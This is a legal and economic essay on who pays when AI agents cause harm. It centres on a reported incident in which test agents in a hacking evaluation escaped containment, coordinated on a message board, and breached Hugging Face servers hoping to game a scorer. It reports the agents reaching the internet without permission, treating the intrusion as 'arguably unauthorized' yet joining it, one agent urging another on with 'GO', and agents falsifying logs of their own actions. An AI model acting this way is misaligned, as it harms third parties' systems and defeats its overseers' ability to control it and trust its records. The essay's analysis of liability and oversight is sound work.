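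*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve any scores.

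The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used another company's storage service through a customer's exposed credentials, and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

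OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI on a separate inquiry. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. Independent evidence therefore exists of what the agents did, but the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, which a negligence claim would depend on, comes mostly from OpenAI.

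Hugging Face has not gone to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million in computing power (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He said the company had neither the time nor the resources for a legal fight (Playtech, *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, in a case OpenAI calls "without merit". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public, and he describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI answered that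 he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Negligence

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury that the law compensates.

The evidence of breach is strong. A common test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), treats a defendant as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

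B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If an intrusion would cost its victims $10 million and a round of testing had a 5 per cent chance of causing one, a company should be willing to spend up to $500,000 to prevent it. Warning signs matter because they raise P.

OpenAI had several warnings. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired and restricted the service, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it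 uses for its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which suggests that a precaution was already available.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That may explain the mistake, but it is a weak defence in a civil case because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties. The better defence is that OpenAI did respond to the outage, and that the agents got out again through a previously unknown flaw. A court would then have to decide whether reasonable care meant fixing each flaw as it appeared or keeping the tests suspended until someone understood why the agents kept looking for flaws.

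Hugging Face could easily show that the intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's test. To prove causation, it would also have to show that harm of this general kind was foreseeable, because an unforeseeable act by someone else can break the causal link between carelessness and injury. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking, and its technical report records that agents in an unrelated training run had already used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May. Those facts would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the agents' conduct was unforeseeable and broke that link.

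Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Other defences remain, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a damages claim by showing that no human chose Hugging Face as a target. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the attack, and it could ask a jury to reduce the damages because Hugging Face's systems had flaws and its users had left credentials exposed. The foreseeability defence is hard to separate from the barred argument, since the most natural reason to call an agent's act unforeseeable is that the agent came up with it without help.

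The injury may be the hardest element to prove because California courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, a rule that isn't specific to AI. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income when a gas leak emptied their neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone there. Much of Hugging Face's loss is probably the cost of staff time, investigation and new credentials, so its lawyers would have to persuade a court that tampering with servers counts as damage to property.

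### Defective products

Under product liability law, a manufacturer that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution, and bystanders can claim as well as buyers. American courts long doubted whether software was a product, but that has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed.

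Product law fits the July intrusion badly because the research model that did most of the damage was never on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but for the test OpenAI had removed safeguards that were in the version customers received. That law applies to what companies put on the market, but some of the most capable agents run inside the laboratories that build them.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of its ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers stay responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control. To help claimants prove their case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes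 a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

Under these rules, a person whose AI assistant erased their family photographs could claim against its maker without showing how the error arose. Hugging Face could not use the rules because only natural persons can claim, the directive excludes property and data used solely for professional purposes, and OpenAI had not placed the research model on the market. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which exempts some open-weight models.

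The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Once a claimant had proved that a defendant breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI system's output. Without that presumption, a European company in Hugging Face's position must rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law and prove that a laboratory's carelessness caused an agent's behaviour.

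### Can an AI agent be an agent in law?

Calling an AI system an "agent" suggests that the company behind it could be liable in the way an employer is. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. LASST relies on a similar intuition when it argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

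In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This can help victims by making it harder for a company to blame its software. In 2024, Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

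But calling a program an instrument does not make its user liable for everything it does, just as a car's owner is not automatically liable for every accident involving the car. When an employee causes harm, a court first finds that the employee committed a wrong and then holds the employer liable for it. A program owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot commit such a wrong, and the court has to examine what the company itself did. Even if courts began to treat AI agents like employees, OpenAI could argue that the attack fell outside their work. California courts would then ask whether such conduct was a typical risk of the enterprise, and hacking seems to be one when a company rewards its programs for hacking.

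### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue under the Act if their losses reach $5,000, but it bars claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would therefore have to show that OpenAI intended the access.

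In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them. He had not meant to cause damage and had tried to limit the copying. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers, and the law did not require intent to cause harm. OpenAI's position differs on the intent to enter, since it had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents inside.

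The most important recent ruling on AI agents and hacking law does not resolve that problem. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site for its users. Amazon could cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) in its favor. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have lent it their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). A district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

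That reasoning assumes that a user directs the agent. The court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction, according to a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). A shopper who sends an assistant to Amazon has chosen the website, but nobody sent the agents in ExploitGym to Hugging Face. If the person or company that set the task counts as having accessed the servers, then OpenAI, as both developer and user, accessed Hugging Face's servers, though perhaps not intentionally. If only whoever chose the target counts, then no person accessed them, and the law against hacking would not apply when agents act most independently.

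The ruling is also provisional. It concerned a preliminary order, the case continues in the lower court, and Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear it, as FindLaw reported. The panel read California's anti-hacking statute the same way as the federal one, but LASST filed its case in a state court, which need not follow a federal court's reading of state law.

LASST was not the victim of the hack, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another statute, here the state's anti-hacking law. To sue, LASST must itself have lost money or property. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The state's supreme court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023,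 when a doctors' association had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, which helps explain why LASST asks for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. LASST still has to prove a violation of the anti-hacking law, which requires knowing access. AB 316 takes away a defence but does not relieve LASST of that burden.

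### Reading a developer's intent from an agent's act

A court might find the missing intent in the agents' own records. One agent, while considering the attack, wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the activity as out of scope and joined anyway. If an employee had written such notes while breaking into a competitor's servers for the company's benefit, prosecutors could have used them against the company, because American law attributes an employee's intent to the employer.

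The objection is that inferring OpenAI's intent from its agents' notes reverses the usual legal reasoning. When an adult sends a child to steal, the law convicts the adult because the adult intended the theft, whatever the child understood. Relying on the agents' notes would instead start with the instrument and assign its apparent purpose to people who may have known nothing about it. Criminal law reserves its heaviest blame for people who chose to do wrong, and the notes a model generates while working on a task are evidence about the model rather than the company's intent.

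The model's training does not show that anyone wanted Hugging Face hacked either. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. It had also trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. This resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, since nobody was trying to produce the habit that spread. It may show carelessness, and perhaps recklessness if somebody saw the risk and ignored it.

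This objection protects only developers who don't know what their agents will do. In much of the law, a person who acts while practically certain of a result counts as intending it. A laboratory that repeated the July test with the same model and the same defences could hardly claim that it didn't expect a second intrusion.

### New offences

Congress is considering a bill that would get around the problem of intent. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent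 could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

For a company in OpenAI's position, knowledge would be easy to prove, because ExploitGym exists to measure hacking ability. The case would then depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Negligence law applies the same test, but here failing it could lead to prison. In the newspaper article announcing his plan, Hawley spoke of charging companies that know what their agents can do. "Had reason to know" also covers a developer that never checked. That removes an incentive to avoid testing, but it also makes criminals of people who were merely careless.

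The standard for operators is less clear. Recklessness in law means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which a program cannot do, so a court would probably have to look for recklessness in the person who ran it. Reasonable supervision will also be hard to define. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Hawley argued at the same hearing for the standards that apply to makers of faulty products, but his bill is milder than strict liability because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. The bill was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Even if passed, it could not lead to criminal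 convictions for the July intrusion, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, raises the sentence for an ordinary offence if the offender used AI as an insidious means, or if the AI made the victim's defence harder or the consequences worse. It also sets a prison term of one to five years for causing harm by distributing deceptive AI-generated images, video or voices without the consent of the person shown. Both provisions are written for a human offender who uses AI as a tool, so neither would apply to agents that act against their operator's wishes.

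Another part of the Italian law comes closer. It instructs the government to create offences, intentional or negligent, for failing to adopt security measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI. Responsibility is to depend on how much control the accused actually had over the system. The omission must create a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or state security, so the theft of code repositories would probably not qualify. Like the American bill, this approach punishes people for what they failed to do before the agent acted, so there is no need to infer their intent from the agent's behaviour.

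### Agents of several companies

In July, all the attacking agents ran at OpenAI, so it made little legal difference which of them did what. But agents from different companies can meet on any public website. Company A's agent could find exposed passwords, company B's agent could work out how to use them, and company C's agent could carry out the intrusion after A's agent tells it to go ahead. Something similar happened inside OpenAI's test, when one agent hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

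If the intrusion needed all three contributions, each was a cause of it, and each company is liable if it was careless. C might have been careless to deploy an agent that takes orders from strangers. OpenAI found that its own agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. But if any of a hundred agents could have supplied the passwords, the harm would have happened without A's agent, and courts ask instead whether its contribution was a substantial factor.

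Sometimes only one agent caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and one pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless either could prove that the shot was not his. The rule works for two hunters who are both in court, but it is much harder to apply to hundreds of agents when some of their owners are unknown and some may have taken reasonable care.

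California lets a victim recover an entire financial loss from any one of several liable defendants. Suppose the loss is $10 million and a jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to A, 30 to B and 20 to C. If A is bankrupt, B and C must cover its share in proportion to their own, so they pay $6 million and $4 million in total. The EU directive also holds manufacturers jointly liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. This better protects victims, but it gives a careful company reason to worry about the solvency of strangers whose agents might interact with its own.

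Dividing the fault requires reliable records, and each company would hold them only for its own agents. The July records suggest that such records could be informative. Wijk and colleagues examined the histories of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But the agents had also learned to falsify the logs of their own actions, and did so at some point in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

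Even identifying the company whose agent caused the harm can take months. In May 2026, the software registry RubyGems suffered an attack involving hundreds of packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly from the package names and coding style, and that OpenAI said it was investigating.

### Agents with no owner

An agent may also have no owner a court can find. Its operator may be anonymous or dissolved, or may have lost control of copies that are still running. Medieval English law dealt with a comparable problem in animals, which also move about, do damage and cannot pay for it. Some of its solutions did not require finding an owner.

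A farmer who found someone else's cow eating his corn could seize it and hold it until somebody paid for the damage. A valuable animal found wandering with no known owner was called an estray. The lord of the manor had it publicly announced and looked after it, and it became his if nobody claimed it within a year and a day. An animal or object that had killed a person was called a deodand and passed to the Crown, whether or not its owner was at fault. Parliament did not abolish deodands until 1846.

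Each of these rules could be adapted to software. A cloud company that finds an unidentified agent on its machines could have the right to stop it and preserve its files as evidence. A public notice could give the owner a short time to come forward and pay for the damage, after which the authorities could delete the agent. Any money or cloud credit the agent controlled could go to its victims. Even if no defendant ever appears, confiscation would also directly affect which agents get copied, because an agent that loses its funds cannot pay to run more copies.

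The comparison doesn't account for copying. A farmer who seized the cow stopped the damage, but a cloud company that stops one copy of an agent may leave a thousand running elsewhere. Some old rules would also not be worth reviving. Under the common law, the keeper of a wild animal lost ownership once it escaped and returned to its natural state, and for native species the keeper's liability generally ended too. A similar rule for software would reward a developer for losing control completely, so whoever released or lost an agent would have to remain liable for what its copies do.

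## Can liability make safer AI systems the more profitable ones?

Even when a court can hold the right company responsible, damages affect which AI systems get copied only if companies expect to pay them and build their systems differently as a result. Economists call this deterrence. A company that must pay for all the harm its product does has a financial reason to buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. If its competitors must pay too, a product without those safeguards becomes more expensive to run than one with them.

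The standard theory comes largely from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the basic model. A firm spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimizes

x + p(x)h

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. It therefore bears the cost of both its precautions and the harm, so it chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the firm provides that level, since less would expose it to damages and more would save it nothing. In theory, then, firms take the same care under both rules.

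### How much risky activity each rule allows

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how often people do something risky. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of taxis, which have some accidents even when every driver takes due care. Under negligence, nobody pays the pedestrians injured in those accidents, so fares are too low and passengers take too many rides, which causes more accidents. Strict liability raises fares to cover the accidents, so passengers take fewer rides.

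Suppose a carefully built AI agent harms a stranger once in a million tasks, at a cost of $100,000. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm despite having been careful. This adds an average of ten cents to the cost of each task, so customers run fewer copies. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing and the strangers who are harmed bear the cost. Both rules therefore influence how developers build a system, but strict liability also influences how many copies of it run.

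Strict liability also requires less of courts, which only have to measure the harm. A court applying negligence must work out what the firm should have done, and it cannot demand a precaution it cannot observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be how hard the staff looked for strange behaviour in a model before releasing it.

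Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives negligence a qualified defence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that it takes better account than strict liability of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion, brings other people benefits worth $5 billion and causes $2 billion of harm. Strict liability would make the model unprofitable, although it leaves people as a whole $4 billion better off. The argument is strongest for open-weight models that developers give away, and weaker when a developer can charge users for most of what they gain.

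Cost is another objection. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate insurance people already have, and could leave them worse off if the extra cost exceeds the gain in safety. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs consume a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

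### When a safeguard does not pay

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. Whether a firm buys it depends on how much of that $100 million the firm would otherwise have paid.

| Firm | Yearly saving under strict liability | Buys it? | Yearly saving under negligence | Buys it? |
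|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $100 million | Yes | $200 million | Yes |
| Has assets of $2 billion | $20 million | No | $40 million | No |
| Has assets of $3 billion | $30 million | No | $60 million | Yes |
| Can pay in full, but courts hold it liable in 40 per cent of cases | $40 million | No | $80 million | Yes |
| The same firm, with damages multiplied by 2.5 | $100 million | Yes | $200 million | Yes |

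A firm with $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, however large the harm. Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it is too poor to pay the damages a court could order, and the threat of damages only partly deters such a firm. A negligence rule deters poor firms better than strict liability does, because a firm that buys the safeguard counts as careful and owes nothing even if the accident happens. If the firm would otherwise face a 2 per cent risk of paying damages, the safeguard removes that whole risk. But this works only if the court knows about the safeguard and expects firms to have it. Courts often take industry practice as their standard, and for a new danger there may be no established practice.

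Firms also escape liability when victims can't trace the harm or can't afford to sue. Shavell's remedy is to divide damages by the probability of being held liable. If that probability is 40 per cent, damages are multiplied by 2.5, and the firm in the example would owe $25 billion. The two problems make each other worse, because a firm with $10 billion could not pay the extra $15 billion, so the multiplier would not change its decision.

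This helps poorly funded firms grow faster. Under strict liability, the firm that can pay in full spends $50 million each year on the safeguard and expects to pay $100 million in damages. The firm with $2 billion skips the safeguard and expects to lose $40 million a year, which leaves it $110 million more each year to spend on lower prices and computing power. It also has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding the accident for ten years. If the accident does bankrupt it, competitors may already have imitated its system, so versions of that system could remain in use after the company closes.

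A large company could exploit the same advantage by leaving risky work to a small contractor. Shavell proposes making the large company liable for the contractor's accidents, which would give it a reason to supervise the contractor.

How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which of them could not pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had earlier treated lack of assets as the industry's main problem, but now thinks that competition for market share matters at least as much. Trout asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would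 behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. They probably would not, but harm could exceed the $20 billion that insurers could cover, and even Alphabet would be judgment-proof in a disaster costing trillions.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to charge for the largest risks before the disaster happens. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. In simplified form, the extra damages would be

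D = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) / probability of the smaller harm

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If it also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a related but much smaller harm, a court would add $10 billion to the damages for that smaller harm. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion a year for the catastrophic risk, even though nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe.

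Courts would struggle to estimate these probabilities, since experts disagree about them by orders of magnitude. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's loss would be lawful. In 2007, it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil would have courts charge for harm that has not yet happened. A developer would also need $10 billion to pay the award, so the proposal depends on large assets or insurance.

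A more basic weakness is that a developer can prevent the small harms without making the catastrophe less likely. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, a laboratory could block its test agents from the internet more securely without finding out why they tried to escape. The discussion of Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests setting higher damages for the kinds of small harm whose prevention also reduces the catastrophic risk. This would help if courts could identify those harms. Weil concedes that some catastrophes may come without near misses, and that liability would probably not deter those.

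Penalties can also be too strong because large awards give developers a reason to avoid learning about risks. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages them from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, although society relies heavily on them for that information.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to carry insurance. If the law made the firm with $2 billion insure the full $10 billion, an insurer that can check for the safeguard would charge about $200 million a year without it and $100 million with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. The firm would then save $100 million by spending $50 million. But if the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, so the firm saves nothing by adding it. Compulsory insurance can then make the firm less careful than before, because it no longer risks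 even its own $2 billion.

The case for insurance therefore depends on how well insurers can judge AI systems. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers would have a stronger reason to judge them accurately than auditors chosen by developers, because insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have recognized it, even if they know little about its size. But they have suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Where insurers cannot measure how careful a developer is, they can still charge more for larger operations or refuse to cover developers who do not take particular precautions. Charging by size would at least slow the spread of risky systems.

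The details of an insurance requirement could decide whether it works. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low limits, such as $100 million, would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price and wait for losses before studying the risk, while the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from insurers other than their own subsidiaries.

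However, insurers may refuse to sell such policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Insurers might not sell cover much above $500 million at all. If the law required developers to buy cover that nobody sells, it would in effect ban AI development. Trout therefore suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or that the government force insurance companies to offer cover jointly.

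*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bringing in other investors through catastrophe bonds. Buyers of these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If developers had to issue them, investors would demand more interest from a developer they considered dangerous. But the bond must define the disaster in advance, so a developer could satisfy investors by reducing only the kinds of harm covered by the definition.

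### A shared pool, as in nuclear power

Several proposals for AI borrow from the Price–Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the 1957 Act as combining strict liability for reactor operators with private insurance and a government backstop. Under the current version, operators carry about $500 million in private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that.

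The arrangement gives operators a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Their insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout attributes this effort partly to the insurer's monopoly on some of the required cover. An insurer with competitors may hesitate to pay for safety research, because once its customers become safer, a rival can offer them a lower price.

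Such a pool would be harder to build for AI because the United States has about 95 commercial reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers. Five developers would have to promise $3.2 billion each to match the nuclear pool. Sharing losses equally also weakens each member's incentive to prevent them. In the $50 million safeguard example, a developer that paid one-fifth of everyone's losses would save only $20 million by adopting it, the same as the firm with $2 billion in assets. The pool therefore needs inspections and individual premiums, because without them it would favour its most careless member.

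*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act caps liability at the insurance available to the industry, so operators have no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. There would also be disputes about what counts as an AI incident, because one is less obvious than a release of radiation.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most existing business insurance policies did not mention AI. Brokers told Trout in 2025 that they would probably cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright infringement. The policies almost certainly excluded the largest dangers, including acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure.

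Insurers have since begun to exclude AI openly. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers trained systems that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which would include most AI agents. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries. The insurer Berkley wrote its own "absolute" AI exclusion, but some cyber and property policies may still pay for AI losses (Jones Day, 2026). By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the Verisk exclusions, according to a lawyer cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*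 (2026).

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the gap to close. They note that insurance against cyberattacks also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But Trout reports that most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

Excluding AI from insurance cover can help or harm safety. A business that loses its cover may choose a safer agent because it now bears the losses itself. But a small business may run the agent uninsured, and if the agent causes an accident larger than the business can pay for, no insurer will cover the rest.

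### Contracts that pass the risk to customers

A developer can also use contracts to shift the cost of harm onto its business customers. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the previous year's fees, and may require the customer to cover claims by third parties. Suppose a telephone company pays $2 million a year for an AI customer-service agent that causes it $30 million in losses. Under that limit, the vendor pays $2 million and the telephone company bears the other $28 million.

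Shavell shows that even without liability, vendors have an incentive to make safer products if customers know how risky each product is. Customers then add the expected loss to the price when they compare products, so a safer vendor can charge more. If customers know only the average risk of all products, nobody will pay extra for a safer one, and in Shavell's model vendors without liability take no care at all. If customers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much.

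Buyers of AI agents, like the telephone company's manager, are often closer to the uninformed customers. A bank that tests several agents before buying one can protect itself better and negotiate different terms. Shifting some risk to customers also makes sense where they control the danger, for example by deciding whether an agent may make payments.

A contract between a developer and its customer cannot take away other people's right to sue the developer. If the customer has promised to cover such claims, the developer can recover the money only if the customer is able to pay.

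### Evidence from other industries

The clearest evidence that having to pay for harm improves safety comes from underground fuel tanks, whose leaks can pollute drinking water. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), studied leaks over 14 years. In the 1990s, Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for clean-ups, so tank owners had to rely on private insurance. Costly leaks fell by more than 20 per cent relative to states that kept their funds. Insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them. This is encouraging for compulsory insurance, but insurers can check a tank's age and construction far more easily than an AI agent's behaviour.

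Liability can also encourage innovation, up to a point. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average cost, liability was associated with about 15 per cent more research spending relative to sales, probably because firms were designing safer products. At very high costs, it was associated with less research spending. The industries also differed in other ways, so the 15 per cent figure is less certain than the one for fuel tanks.

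Liability can reach a supplier when its customer cannot pay. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. Large suppliers then withdrew from the implant market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patenting fell substantially for implants compared with other medical devices. AI developers also supply a general-purpose component to many businesses. If deployers went bankrupt and developers faced the claims, developers might stop serving risky fields such as medicine, including uses that save lives.

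### Harms that no payment can follow

Some harms are too large for damages to deter. In the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent an even larger disaster. If a system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

Money cannot compensate a person for their own death either. Shavell notes that strict liability normally protects customers who underestimate a risk, because they receive compensation if they are harmed. Compensation cannot protect them this way when the risk is fatal, so customers who underestimate such a risk will take more of it than they would want.

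Other harms are small for each victim or hard to trace. Suppose an AI tool is behind 30 per cent of a certain type of fraud, but no victim can tell whether it was used against them. Courts usually require a probability above 50 per cent that the defendant caused the harm, so the tool's developer would pay none of them. Under proportional liability, it would pay each victim 30 per cent of their loss. That would restore its incentive to make the tool safer, if courts could estimate the percentage and enough victims sued. Proportional liability would not help with a harm such as the gradual decline of local newspapers, which has many causes and no obvious defendant.

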